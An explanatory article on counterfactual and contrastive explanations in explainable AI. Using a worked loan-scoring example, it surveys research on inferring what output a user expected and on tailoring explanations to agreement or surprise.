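# Counterfactual explanations that reconcile model outputs with user expectations

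## What these explanations compare, and the terms they use

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of an input, close to the original, for which a model gives a different output. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Many methods choose the different output based on the model alone, but another approach starts from the output the user expected.

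Suppose a loan officer reads an application and expects the bank's model to approve it, but the model declines it. A list of the factors that weighed most may not resolve the officer's confusion, because the officer already knew about the debts and the missed payment and still expected approval. It would probably help more to know how the application would have had to differ for the model to approve it. An officer who had expected the decline might only want to check that the model had declined for sensible reasons.

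This suggests a two-part rule. If the output matches what the user expected, the explanation should show the factors that decided it. If it doesn't, the explanation should show the smallest change to the input that would have produced the expected output. The rule is a hypothesis about people, and the experiment in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021) supported only the first part. The rule's terms must be defined before either part can be tested, and they are easiest to define using a model that a reader can work out by hand.

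### The example model

The model scores a loan application using three numbers: yearly income in thousands, debt ratio (the percentage of income spent on debt repayments) and the number of missed payments.

z = 0.05(income − 50) − 0.10(debt ratio − 30) − 0.8(missed payments) + 1

The model declines applications that score below 0, refers those from 0 to below 1 to a person, and approves those at 1 or more. Income can range from 20 to 100 thousand, the debt ratio from 0 to 60 percent, and missed payments from 0 to 5. Someone with an income of 50 thousand, a debt ratio of 30 percent and no missed payments scores exactly 1, the minimum for approval. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.05 to the score, and each extra percentage point of debt ratio subtracts 0.10. Each missed payment subtracts 0.8, as much as losing 16 thousand of income or adding 8 points of debt ratio. Real credit models have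 more inputs and rarely just add up their effects.

The officer's applicant has an income of 60, a debt ratio of 40 and one missed payment. The score is 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.8 + 1 = −0.3, and the model declines. Here is what happens to the score when parts of the application change and the rest stays as it was:

| Change to the application | z | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | Decline |
| Debt ratio 37 instead of 40 | 0.0 | Refer |
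| Income 66 instead of 60 | 0.0 | Refer |
| No missed payment | 0.5 | Refer |
| Debt ratio 27 instead of 40 | 1.0 | Approve |
| Income 86 instead of 60 | 1.0 | Approve |
| No missed payment, and debt ratio 35 | 1.0 | Approve |

### Fact, foil and the kinds of explanation

The fact is the output that the model gave, and the foil is the alternative that the user has in mind. For the loan officer, the fact is decline and the foil is approve. The philosopher Peter Lipton introduced these terms in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) distinguishes a foil, which is an outcome that did not happen, from a counterfactual, which is a hypothetical case in which the cause was different. For a model, the foil is therefore an alternative output, while the counterfactual is a hypothetical input.

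A factual explanation gives the input features that led to the output and mentions no alternative. For this applicant, it might list how each feature changed the score compared with an applicant who has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and a clean record: the debt ratio lowered it by 1.0, the missed payment lowered it by 0.8, and the income raised it by 0.5. A contrastive explanation answers "why decline rather than approve?", for example by stating that the debt ratio is too high for approval given this income and a missed payment. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed application and its result. For example, the model would have referred the case to a person if the debt ratio had been 37 instead of 40.

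That last statement is true but does not help the officer, who expected "approve." The officer needs a targeted counterfactual, one that produces the expected output rather than just a different one. The last three rows of the table are targeted counterfactuals.

A different output may not be the expected one, because the model has three outputs. "Not decline" covers both refer and approve, and a foil is usually only one part of what did not happen. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates this with a character who drinks water because he is thirsty. Thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. Similarly, removing the missed payment in the loan model changes decline to refer, so the missed payment explains why the output was decline rather than refer. It cannot by itself explain why the output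 was decline rather than approve, since without it the applicant is still half a point short of approval.

Now suppose that the bank abolishes referral and declines everyone who scores below 1. Approve is then the only alternative to decline, so the nearest input with a different output must produce the output the officer expected. In this case, contrastive and counterfactual explanations are nearly the same. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that the two are distinct when a model chooses among many classes, but that the distinction blurs when it chooses between two.

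A contrastive explanation need not change the input at all. Buçinca and colleagues built a system that recommends physical exercises. Its explanations compare the recommended exercise with the one a person would probably have picked and list only how the two differ, without changing anyone's data.

Authors do not use these words consistently. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) says that people often conflate the two kinds, and reserves "counterfactual" for a statement of the input changes that would lead to the foil, which it calls the target class. In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, a "counterfactual" explanation tells the user why the system produced one output instead of another, so it is contrastive in the sense above. That paper's experiment therefore bears on the second part of the rule less directly than the word "counterfactual" suggests.

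Formal papers give "contrastive explanation" a further meaning. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) defines it as a set of input values such that the classification would differ if all of them were different. This definition does not include a foil. "Change set" is a plainer name for a smallest such set. For the declined applicant, the missed payment alone is a change set, although changing it only moves the decision to "refer". *Why this and not that?* (2025) stays closer to ordinary speech. It starts with "Why P, but not Q?", a question people often ask when an expected outcome doesn't occur, and looks for the smallest difference that separates two logical formulas. For one version of the problem, it proves that when the actual situation is completely specified, as in a filled-in loan application, the answer corresponds to a change set with the fewest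 possible features.

### Where the ideas came from

Lipton was trying to understand why the same cause can satisfy one person but not another. His later paper *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. If other countries had the drought too, it cannot explain why the famine struck India rather than them, but the government's failure to store food may. Both questions are about the same famine, but they have different foils, which are the alternatives it is compared with.

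The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a contrast is explained by something that caused the fact but would not have caused the foil. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him, and an invitation from Monash would not have taken him to Oxford. Lipton objected that this test is too easy to pass. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass the test but would explain nothing about his choice. Lipton's own condition is that the cause should mark a difference, present in the case of the fact, with nothing corresponding to it in the case of the foil. An officer who compares the declined applicant with an approved one therefore learns little from the missed payment if both applicants missed one.

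Lipton thinks that comparing two people is often a substitute for comparing one person with how they might have been. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we would like to compare Smith with a Smith who stayed well. We can't observe that second Smith, so we use Jones instead. This comparison is easier with a model than with a patient, because anyone with access to the model can run it again on a changed application and see the result.

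Lipton, following Lewis, noted that questions which reason backward, from a different outcome to what must have been different before it, tend to have no definite answer. If the runner had lost the race, we can't say what would have been different earlier. This problem applies to models as well as patients, and the table shows it on a small scale. If the model had approved, the debt ratio might have been lower, the income might have been higher, or two inputs might have changed at once. The foil alone doesn't determine which input changed, so another condition is needed, and the usual choice is to ask for the smallest change.

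Miller applied this philosophy to explainable AI in a review that drew on a survey of more than 250 social science publications on explanation. Miller claims that people tend to ask for explanations of events they find abnormal or unexpected, and that the foil is then the event they expected. This suggests that designers should find out what the user expected and explain why the model produced its output instead.

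Miller's review also contains something close to the two-part rule. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber propose that people ask plain questions ("why does this have that property?") mostly out of curiosity, and contrastive ones mostly when something unexpected has happened. Most authors in the review disagree, and think that every why-question has a foil, stated or not. If the majority is right, a factual explanation is a contrastive one with the foil left unstated, and the two halves of the rule are less different in kind than they look. In any case, leaving the foil unstated calls for a longer answer. Lipton argued that answering "why this rather than not this?" means giving all the causes, which is more than most people want to hear.

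The word "counterfactual" entered the field mainly through law. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, and that the inner workings of a complex model would mean little to a member of the public. They proposed telling a loan applicant, for example, that the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have granted it if the income had been £45,000. In general form, the explanation is that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else the same. Ideally the values change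 as little as possible, and Wachter and colleagues gave a formula for finding such changes. They also thought that several different counterfactuals would often help a person more than the single closest one.

Eight years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union did find a right to an explanation in the regulation. The court added that a national court could accept as clear enough an explanation that states how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but it did not require such a statement.

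### Expected, wanted and correct outputs

Miller's foil is the output that someone expected, whereas Wachter and colleagues write about the "desired" result. The two are easy to confuse in the example of the refused loan, because people who apply for loans often both want and expect to get them. But an applicant who remembers the missed payment may want approval and expect a decline. If the model declines, the output matches the expectation, so under the two-part rule the applicant gets the deciding factors. Wachter and colleagues would still offer a counterfactual, since they recommend one for every automated decision, favourable or not, partly to help people get a better result next time. A counterfactual would probably be more useful to this applicant. The two-part rule seems to suit people who judge an output, like the officer, better than people who are affected by it.

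Explaining a decision to an officer and advising the applicant can also call for opposite changes. For example, the model might approve an applicant with an income of 86, a debt ratio of 40 and one missed payment, giving a score of exactly 1. An officer who expected a decline needs a targeted counterfactual that makes the applicant look worse, such as that at an income of 65 the score would have been −0.05 and the model would have declined. That is the right answer for the officer, though it would be absurd as advice to the applicant.

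"Expectation" can mean either what the user thought the model would do or what the user thought it should do. Someone who has worked with a harsh model for a year may predict that it will reject a loan applicant while believing that the applicant deserves the loan. Buçinca and colleagues use a foil of the "should" kind, predicting the choice an average person would make on the same task rather than what that person thinks the AI will recommend.

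The correct output is separate from both what the model produces and what the officer expects. For a loan, it might depend on whether the applicant would repay, which neither the officer nor the model knows at the time of the decision. Buçinca and colleagues point out that AI systems go wrong because of biased data, limits in the model or unforeseen circumstances. Officers also make mistakes, such as misreading files. A counterfactual explanation cannot settle who is right, because it describes only what the model responds to. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare a counterfactual to a statement about somebody's beliefs: if a man trusts a woman because of her star sign, "if she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" is true of him however silly the belief. Similarly, the example model would have approved the first applicant at a debt ratio of 27, but the formula for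 z does not show whether that applicant would then have been any more likely to repay.

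## Finding out what the user expected

To build a targeted counterfactual, a system needs to know which output the user expected, and people rarely say. Miller points out that a person will often just ask "Why X?" and leave out the foil, the output they expected instead. If there are only two possible outputs, the system can infer the foil. But a loan officer puzzled by the model's "decline" may have expected either "refer" or "approve", and if a tool recommends one of seven exercises, the user may have expected any of the other six.

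People can often fill in the foil from context, but a machine usually can't. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household robot helping to bake a birthday cake. The heavily iced cake must stay cool but is too big for the fridge, so the robot puts it on the patio table. The user asks, "Why did you put the cake outside?" The literal answer is that the cake needs to stay cool, which the user already knows. The user probably means "why outside rather than in the fridge?", and the useful answer is that the cake doesn't fit. Someone who expected the cake to be in the hallway could use the same words, but would need to hear that the patio is colder.

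A request for an explanation suggests that the output surprised the user. In a survey on household robots, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) found that people who were more surprised by a robot's behaviour were more likely to want an explanation. But knowing that a user was surprised doesn't reveal what they expected instead. And many systems explain every output without waiting for a question, so they can't use requests as a sign of surprise.

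### Asking the user

The most direct method is to ask before showing the output. The officer reads the application, enters "approve", and only then sees that the model declined. The system can then compare two recorded answers and has nothing to guess. The cost is an extra decision on every case, including all those where the officer would have agreed with the model anyway. Frequent requests for feedback can also frustrate people and reduce their trust, as Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) note in *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*

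The answer may also not quite reflect what the user expected. An officer who enters "approve" may be recording what they think the model should do, not what they thought it would do. An officer with no clear view still has to enter something, and then gets an explanation built around an expectation they never had.

Asking afterwards takes less effort, because the question only comes up when the user objects to something. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, suggests that users name the foil themselves by asking "why did you do X instead of F?" This can also make the answer shorter. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) discusses systems that plan a series of actions. If the user doesn't name a foil, the explanation has to justify the system's plan over every plan that the user might have considered best.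 If the user names one, the explanation can cover only that plan and give more detail about why it is worse. The user can give a condition that the expected plan would meet, such as avoiding a certain road, instead of spelling out the whole plan. But one answer may lead the user to raise another foil, so the process can take several rounds.

When users report their expectations after seeing the model's output, hindsight is likely to distort their answers. An officer who has just seen "decline" may remember having had doubts about the application all along. Asking afterwards also misses users who expected something else but don't bother to object.

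When there are only a few possible outputs, a system can explain every alternative instead of finding out which one the user expected. It could tell the declined applicant that the model would have referred the application at a debt ratio of 37 and approved it at 27. With seven exercises, the same approach would take six comparisons, and few people would read them all.

### Predicting the foil

A system that doesn't ask has to guess, and the simplest guesses use general ideas about what people tend to expect. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, do this for automated homes and offices, where devices follow rules such as "if the room is warmer than 25°C and someone is in it, turn on the fan". When a user asks about something the system did, the method scores every other rule on four factors:

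- how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that fired
- whether this user wrote it
- how often it fires
- how often the system has explained it to the user before

Suppose the air conditioning came on because the room was warmer than 25°C, someone was in it and it was summer. The fan rule shares two of these three conditions, so its similarity score is 2/3. The method then picks the rule whose scores come closest overall to the best score on every factor, and treats that rule's action as the foil.

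This method requires no effort from the user, but it needs a history of the system's rules and explanations. It will tend to err towards rules that the user already knows well, because three of the four factors favour them. Herbold and colleagues showed that the method runs in four test scenarios, but did not test whether it picks the action that people had in mind.

Buçinca and colleagues instead learned people's expectations from the choices they made. In their exercise task, a participant reads about a fictional person and chooses the best of seven exercises for them. One of these people, Natalie, is a retired 62-year-old who is not very active and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, and the participant also reads that many people would choose resistance training. According to the explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does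 more for flexibility.

Four modules produce this explanation. A task model chooses the fact (pilates), and a human model chooses the foil (resistance training). A contrast module works out where the two differ. A presentation module uses the language model GPT-4 to turn the differences into prose and add everyday knowledge, for example that cardio helps with weight loss. One of the researchers read the explanations for every character in the experiment and found that GPT-4 sometimes mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major errors.

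The task model and the human model use the same formula with different weights:

score = **w** · **g**(x, y)

Here x is the person and y is the exercise. **g** is a list of seven numbers that describe how well the exercise suits the person: whether it is too hard, whether it is too easy, how well it serves each of three goals (cardio, muscle and flexibility), and whether it matches the person's preferences about being indoors and being in a group. **w** contains each number's weight. The task model's weights come from rankings by an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement.

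To learn the human weights, Buçinca and colleagues asked 20 people to choose an exercise for each of five characters, without help from an AI. Each of the 100 choices shows that the person preferred one exercise to six others, which gives 600 pairs. The researchers subtracted one exercise's list **g** from the other's in each pair, then trained a linear classifier to predict from these differences which exercise the person had preferred. The classifier's coefficients are the human weights.

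The classifier picked the preferred exercise in 69% of the choices held back from training, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method reached 86% on the expert's rankings. People were harder to predict than the expert partly because they were split over some characters, though they largely agreed about others.

The foil is the exercise with the highest human score, excluding the one that the AI chose:

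foil = the y with the highest **w**_human · **g**(x, y), where y ≠ fact

On 50 new characters, the human model and the expert model gave the same answer 60% of the time, although individual people matched the expert only about 30% of the time. Averaging over many people cancels out some of their mistakes. The human model will therefore often predict that people agree with the AI, and the exclusion rule then discards that prediction and takes the runner-up. As a result, the system always presents a disagreement, and it can't apply the two-part rule because it can't identify users who agree with the output.

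Other methods often use the task model's own second choice as the foil, which requires no data about people. Buçinca and colleagues found that this produced the same foil as modelling people about 63% of the time.

The contrast module then calculates a weighted difference:

Δ = **w**_expert ∘ **g**(x, fact) − **w**_expert ∘ **g**(x, foil)

The symbol ∘ means that each number in **g** is multiplied by its own weight, and the results are kept separate rather than added into one score. Positive entries in Δ favour the fact, negative entries favour the foil, and the explanation omits any that are zero. Suppose, using invented numbers for Natalie, that pilates gets 0.5 for muscle and 1.5 for flexibility, resistance training gets 1.0 and 0.2, and they tie on everything else. Then Δ is −0.5 for muscle and +1.3 for flexibility, so the explanation would acknowledge that resistance training is better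 for muscle and give flexibility as the reason for pilates.

Both terms use the expert's weights. The human weights determine only which exercise to compare with the AI's choice. Participants can therefore learn from the explanation what pilates does better, but not that people who choose resistance training may be giving too much weight to muscle.

### Does a better foil help?

Buçinca and colleagues tested the system on 628 people. Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks under one of five conditions, then another five alone. The researchers measured learning by the score on the last five tasks, adjusted for the score on the first five. They simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It was right on 10 of the 14 tasks, and on the other four it recommended whichever wrong answer the human model ranked highest.

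One group had no AI. A second group saw a one-sided explanation, which gave only the reasons for the AI's choice. Two groups saw the AI's choice compared with a foil, one group with the predicted foil and the other with a foil picked at random. The last group chose an exercise before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the system used their choice as the foil. If their choice matched the AI's, they got a one-sided explanation.

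| Condition | Post-test score | Significantly better than no AI? | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 0.47 | Yes | 58% |
| User's own answer as foil | 0.43 | Yes | 59% |
| Random foil | 0.41 | Yes | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | No | 58% |
| No AI | 0.32 | – | – |

People who saw a predicted foil learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.02 after correcting for multiple comparisons), though the difference was a modest 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The predicted foil's lead over the random foil was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Its lead over the user's own answer was not significant, and neither was the difference between the user's own answer and a one-sided explanation. The comparisons with the no-AI group may slightly favor the AI groups, because the researchers excluded people who scored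 close to chance only from the AI groups.

The group that answered first is the most relevant to the two-part rule. These people got reasons for the output when they agreed with it and a comparison with their own answer when they didn't. This is close to what the rule recommends, although the comparison did not involve a changed input. They did not learn significantly more than people who always got one-sided explanations, which is some evidence against the rule, at least as a way to teach people. However, this group also saw the AI's advice only after committing to an answer, and annoyance at having their choice criticised may have offset the benefit of an exact foil.

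They do seem to have been annoyed, and they felt less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil. Still, their first answers improved over the session, and even their wrong answers moved up the expert's ranking. A human model trained on unaided choices will therefore probably predict foils less accurately as people learn from the explanations.

None of the comparisons reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people who had its advice were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Buçinca and colleagues had wondered whether seeing two options would make people more critical of the AI's suggestion, but when the AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too. Earlier studies had found that people who answer before seeing the AI's advice rely less on wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this didn't happen here because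 an argument aimed at someone's own choice is more persuasive than a general one.

### What happens when the guess is wrong

An explanation that uses the wrong foil can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the loan officer expected the model to refer the applicant, but the system guesses that the officer expected an approval. It reports that the model would have approved the application at a debt ratio of 27 instead of 40. The officer may conclude that the model rates the application far lower than they did, even though a ratio of 37 would have produced the referral they expected.

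The harm done by a wrong guess depends on how the explanation uses the foil. When one rule fires and the user expected another, Herbold and colleagues' system uses a template to explain that the actual action happened instead of the expected one because the conditions for the actual action were met. The reason is the same whichever foil the system picks, so a wrong guess only names the wrong alternative. The reason would be more useful if it also covered why the other rule didn't fire. When nothing happens, the template explains why the expected action did not occur, so a wrong guess makes the whole explanation irrelevant. For example, the user might learn why the fan stayed off when they were wondering about the blinds.

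Showing users a wrong foil can also lead them to choose it. When participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment rejected the AI's exercise, they were more likely to choose the foil if the screen had shown it to them. Random foils had about as much effect as predicted ones. So a system that later checks its guesses against what users choose may overestimate their accuracy, because showing the foils influenced those choices.

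Buçinca and colleagues think the gap between predicted and random foils was small because almost any exercise meets some of a person's needs. A good guess may matter more in medicine, where a randomly chosen treatment would often be useless or harmful, and comparing it with the recommended one would waste a clinician's time. They also think that models of individual users would do better than one model of the average person, though they did not build any.

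### Reading disagreement from eye movements

Watching how an individual reacts is one way to learn about them without asking. Selim and colleagues showed 30 people 154 photographs with captions and told them the captions came from a machine learning model. Half of the captions contained one wrong word. Participants marked whether they agreed with each caption while an eye tracker and a camera recorded them. The researchers then tried to predict the participants' answers from the recordings.

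They measured success by balanced accuracy, which averages the detector's accuracy on disagreements and its accuracy on agreements, so guessing scores 50%. Detectors trained on some people's eye movements and tested on others reached about 57%. Detectors trained and tested on the same person reached 68.4% on average. Detectors using only facial expressions did no better than chance, and adding facial expressions to the eye data made the results worse.

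The personalised figure is probably too high because it uses whichever of nine combinations of eye measures and time windows worked best for each person. The best single combination for everyone reached 63.1%. The detector is also meant to spare people from answering questions, but training it first takes more than a hundred answers from each person. Participants provided about 136 usable answers each.

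False alarms would also be common in ordinary use. At 68.4%, the personalised detectors caught about 70% of disagreements and wrongly flagged about a third of agreements. If a user disagreed with 10 outputs out of 100, the detector would catch 7 of them and raise 30 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be real. Interrupting the user with a question at every alarm could easily be more annoying than asking about every tenth output.

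Even a perfect detector of this kind would reveal only that the user disagrees, not the foil. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 19 intensive-care doctors paid more visual attention to unsafe AI recommendations than to safe ones. This suggests that they noticed something was wrong, but it doesn't show which treatment they had expected. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), which studies reading assistants that follow a user's gaze, warns that the same gaze pattern can come from confusion, checking, familiarity or tiredness. It recommends treating gaze as a hypothesis and confirming it with the user, so the system would still have to ask the question that eye tracking was meant to avoid.

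Eye movements might still help to identify the foil if the candidates are visible on the screen. An officer who keeps glancing at the "approve" button, for example, may have expected an approval. Riveiro (2024), in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, listed eye tracking to predict the foil among her new studies. Riveiro co-wrote *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* and leads XPECT, a project at Jönköping University in Sweden. The university's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* gives XPECT's two main questions as how to model people's expectations and how to use such a model to tailor explanations. The plan includes laboratory tests and case studies with clinicians and teachers. Riveiro's later talk *Explainable AI* still listed expectations and user models as future work. A project at Chalmers University of Technology, also in Sweden, takes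 a more formal approach. *ExpRESAS* describes its plan to develop a language for stating what people expect of a system, so that the system can determine when to explain itself.

### Choosing what will surprise this user

Spillner and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to explain its decision without knowing the foil. If the robot and the user reach different conclusions about where to put the cake, they must differ over some fact or rule. Spillner and colleagues call this difference the uncommon ground. The robot can look for the part of its reasoning that the user is least likely to share, and explain that.

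To do this, the robot records how much support each fact and rule has from its dealings with this user. A fact has strong support if the user told the robot about it, and somewhat less if the robot knows the user has seen it. A rule gains support if the user has followed it, or if the robot has acted on it before without objection. When the user asks for an explanation, the robot presents whichever part of its reasoning has the least support.

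In the cake example, the user told the robot that the cake was for later, and has been in the kitchen, so they know how warm it is. The robot has also stored food elsewhere before when it didn't fit in the fridge, and the user didn't mind. The robot has no evidence that the user knows the patio's temperature, so it mentions only that. This is the right answer for a user who expected to find the cake in the hallway, and the robot can give it without knowing about that expectation.

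The same idea could work for the loan officer. Suppose the officer entered the applicant's income and discussed the missed payment with the applicant, while the debt ratio came in automatically from a credit agency. The debt ratio is then the best thing to mention, whether the officer expected an approval or a referral. But if the officer had read all three numbers and thought a debt ratio of 40 was acceptable, repeating the number would not help, because the disagreement would be about how much the debt ratio should count. A rule-based robot can look up how much support a rule has, but most machine learning models don't store their reasoning as separate rules.

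The method also needs a long shared history, so it suits a household robot better than a website that someone visits once. It typically errs by telling people something they already learned when the robot wasn't there. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that several facts may lack support at once, and that people change their minds. They have not tested the method with users.

The argument also has a gap, because the disagreement may come from something only the user knows. Suppose the user agrees that the cake is too big for the fridge and that the patio is cold, but also knows that the neighbour's dog gets onto the patio. Nothing in the robot's reasoning would surprise this user, so searching it for the least familiar part would turn up the wrong thing. A user who could name the foil, by asking "why not the hallway?", would at least get an answer about the hallway, and might then think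 to mention the dog.

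## Choosing the explanation from agreement or conflict

If the loan officer hasn't recorded an answer in advance, the system has to estimate whether the output will surprise them. In *Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2021) make this estimate from the model's training data, without needing data about users. They assume that someone who knows how often each output occurs will form certain expectations, and check the prediction against those. *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) describes the method more fully and adds a second experiment.

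The method explains decision trees, which test the input one condition at a time. The result of each test determines the next one, until the tree reaches a prediction. The usual explanation lists the values of the features tested along this path. Other features had no effect on the prediction.

One of the trees predicts whether a childcare centre will give a child priority, put them on the waiting list or reject their application. The application describes the parents' employment, the family's housing, social situation and current childcare, and the child's health.

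### Calculating what someone might expect

The method calculates two kinds of probability by counting past cases. The prior probability of an output, P(C), is its share of all cases. The posterior probability, P(C | x), is its share of the cases with feature value x. In the childcare data, 32% of all children got priority, but only 11% of children with good current childcare did.

For each feature value x in an application, the method makes three comparisons. C is the output the tree predicted, and R, the rival, is the most common other output among cases with x.

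1. P(C | x) against P(C): does x make the predicted output more or less likely than usual?
2. P(R | x) against P(R): does x make the rival more likely than usual?
3. P(R | x) against P(C | x): given x, is the rival more likely than the predicted output?

The method expresses each comparison as one of six phrases. For example, 80% compared with 40% becomes "a great deal more likely". The phrases come from earlier research on how people describe differences in probability, and the original version matched people's wording 72% of the time.

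The centre put 54% of children with good current childcare on the waiting list, compared with 34% of children overall. It gave priority to 11% of those with good childcare, compared with 32% overall, and rejected the other 35%. Someone who knew these figures might therefore expect a child with good childcare, average health and parents with challenging jobs to go on the waiting list, but the tree predicts priority.

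The method then checks whether the expected output differs from the prediction and whether a feature value that seemed important is missing from the tree's path. In this case the output differs, but current childcare is on the path, so the conflict is only about the output.

### Four kinds of conflict

Combining the two checks gives four kinds of conflict. Maruf and colleagues label them with formulas, but plain names are easier to follow:

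| Conflict | What the feature value suggests | What the tree does | Childcare example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely output | The predicted output is unlikely | Predicts it, using the feature | Critical childcare makes the waiting list less likely (19% against 34% overall), but the tree predicts the waiting list |
| Rival output | A particular other output | Predicts something else, using the feature | Good childcare suggests the waiting list rather than priority (54% against 11%), but the tree predicts priority |
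| Rival output, unused feature | A particular other output | Predicts something else, without using the feature | Ordinary parental jobs suggest the waiting list rather than priority (47% against 19%), but the tree predicts priority and ignores the jobs |
| Unused feature | The predicted output | Predicts it, without using the feature | Challenging parental jobs make priority more likely (46% against 32% overall), and the tree predicts priority but ignores the jobs |

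The exact conditions are:

- **Unlikely output:** P(C | x) is lower than P(C) or about the same, and C is less likely than not given x.
- **Rival output, with or without an unused feature:** P(C | x) is lower than P(C) or about the same, P(R | x) is higher than P(R), and R is the most likely output given x.
- **Unused feature:** P(C | x) is higher than P(C), C is the most likely output given x, and x points to C more strongly than at least one feature value on the tree's path does.

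Only the rival conflicts supply a foil. An unlikely-output conflict suggests that the prediction will surprise people, but not what they expected instead.

An application can contain several conflicts of the same kind. Each explanation deals with one feature value, so the method picks the conflict with the strongest phrase and breaks ties by the difference in probability.

The explanation has two parts, a preamble and a resolution. The preamble gives the expectation and the figures behind it. For the child above, it says that good childcare would lead one to expect the waiting list (54%) far more than priority (11%). The resolution then gives the tree's path: when the parents' jobs are challenging and the child's health is average, children with good childcare almost always get priority. If the tree didn't use the feature, the resolution starts by saying that the feature makes no difference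 here.

The two parts are compatible because they describe different groups. The 11% applies to all children with good childcare, while the near-certainty applies only to those who also have average health and parents with challenging jobs.

Most of the method would work with other models. The expectations come from the data, and only the check on whether a feature mattered depends on the type of model.

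### How users rated the explanations

Maruf and colleagues tested the explanations with 83 people. Of these, 41 judged childcare applications and 42 judged whether customers would leave a telecoms company. In each scenario, participants saw the features along with the prior and posterior probabilities, and guessed the output. They then saw the tree's prediction and two explanations side by side. One gave only the tree's path, and the other added the treatment of the conflict. The table shows how often people preferred each one, leaving out those who liked both or neither:

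| Conflict | Childcare: conflict explanation / path only | Telecoms: conflict explanation / path only |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely output | 33 / 12 | 46 / 21 |
| Rival output | 33 / 13 | 23 / 6 |
| Rival output, unused feature | 38 / 14 | 34 / 31 |
| Unused feature | 8 / 6 | 14 / 20 |
| All | 112 / 45 | 117 / 78 |

People clearly preferred the longer explanation when it addressed an unexpected output that the feature had helped produce. They had no significant preference when the only surprise was that the tree hadn't used a feature.

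The results also depended on what each participant had guessed. The childcare group rated how well each explanation helped them understand the AI's reasoning on a five-point scale. The conflict explanation scored 3.61 whether or not their guess matched the prediction, while the path alone scored 3.20 when it matched and 2.66 when it didn't. A list of deciding factors seems to satisfy people less when the prediction surprises them, as the two-part rule would suggest.

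People whose guess matched the prediction also found more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in the conflict explanation than in the path alone, but those whose guess differed did not. In the telecoms group, people preferred the conflict explanation only when the prediction differed from their guess.

Participants may have preferred conflict explanations because they were longer, averaging 60 words against 29 for paths. People often prefer longer explanations, but length is probably not the whole reason, since some of the longer explanations were no more popular than the paths. The ratings also don't show whether people made better decisions. Participants in the childcare group were more willing to act on a prediction after a conflict explanation, which is an improvement only if the prediction is right.

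Maruf and colleagues stress that their method finds plausible expectations, and they don't claim that users hold them. Their results suggest a large gap between these plausible expectations and users' real ones. Every scenario in the experiment contained a conflict, but the average ratings imply that participants' guesses differed from the prediction in only about a third of the childcare cases and a quarter of the telecoms cases, even counting "can't decide" as a difference. A few scenarios had only an unused-feature conflict, where the output shouldn't surprise users, but there were too few of these to account for the gap.

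The method probably finds too many conflicts because it considers one feature at a time. Most applications have some feature that points away from the final output, but a person who sees the whole application can weigh that feature against the others. The method found at least one conflict in 78% of the childcare test cases and in all of the telecoms cases. A system that used it to choose between a factual and a contrastive explanation would therefore usually choose the contrastive one.

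### Expecting the output for a different reason

An unused-feature conflict doesn't fit neatly into the two-part rule, because the user expects the right output for the wrong reason. Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 50 and one missed payment. The officer expects the model to decline the application because of the missed payment. The model does decline it, with a score of −1.8, but it would also have declined it without the missed payment, with a score of −1.0.

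Comparing outputs would not reveal this. It could matter for the next applicant, because the officer may keep believing that a clean record would have changed the decision.

In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) explain predictions to people without machine learning expertise. Their method uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the loan example does, and looks for features with unexpected effects rather than for unexpected outputs. In their experiment, the explanations helped people judge whether predictions were accurate, and people were more satisfied with them.

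This seems to conflict with the lack of interest in unused features that Maruf and colleagues found. But according to Maruf and colleagues, Biran and McKeown's users were comparing an explanation of an unexpected effect with no explanation. The childcare and telecoms groups compared it with a path that already showed which features the tree had used. People may also not prefer information that would help them catch an error. *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2024) later extended the idea of addressing surprising predictions to logistic regression.

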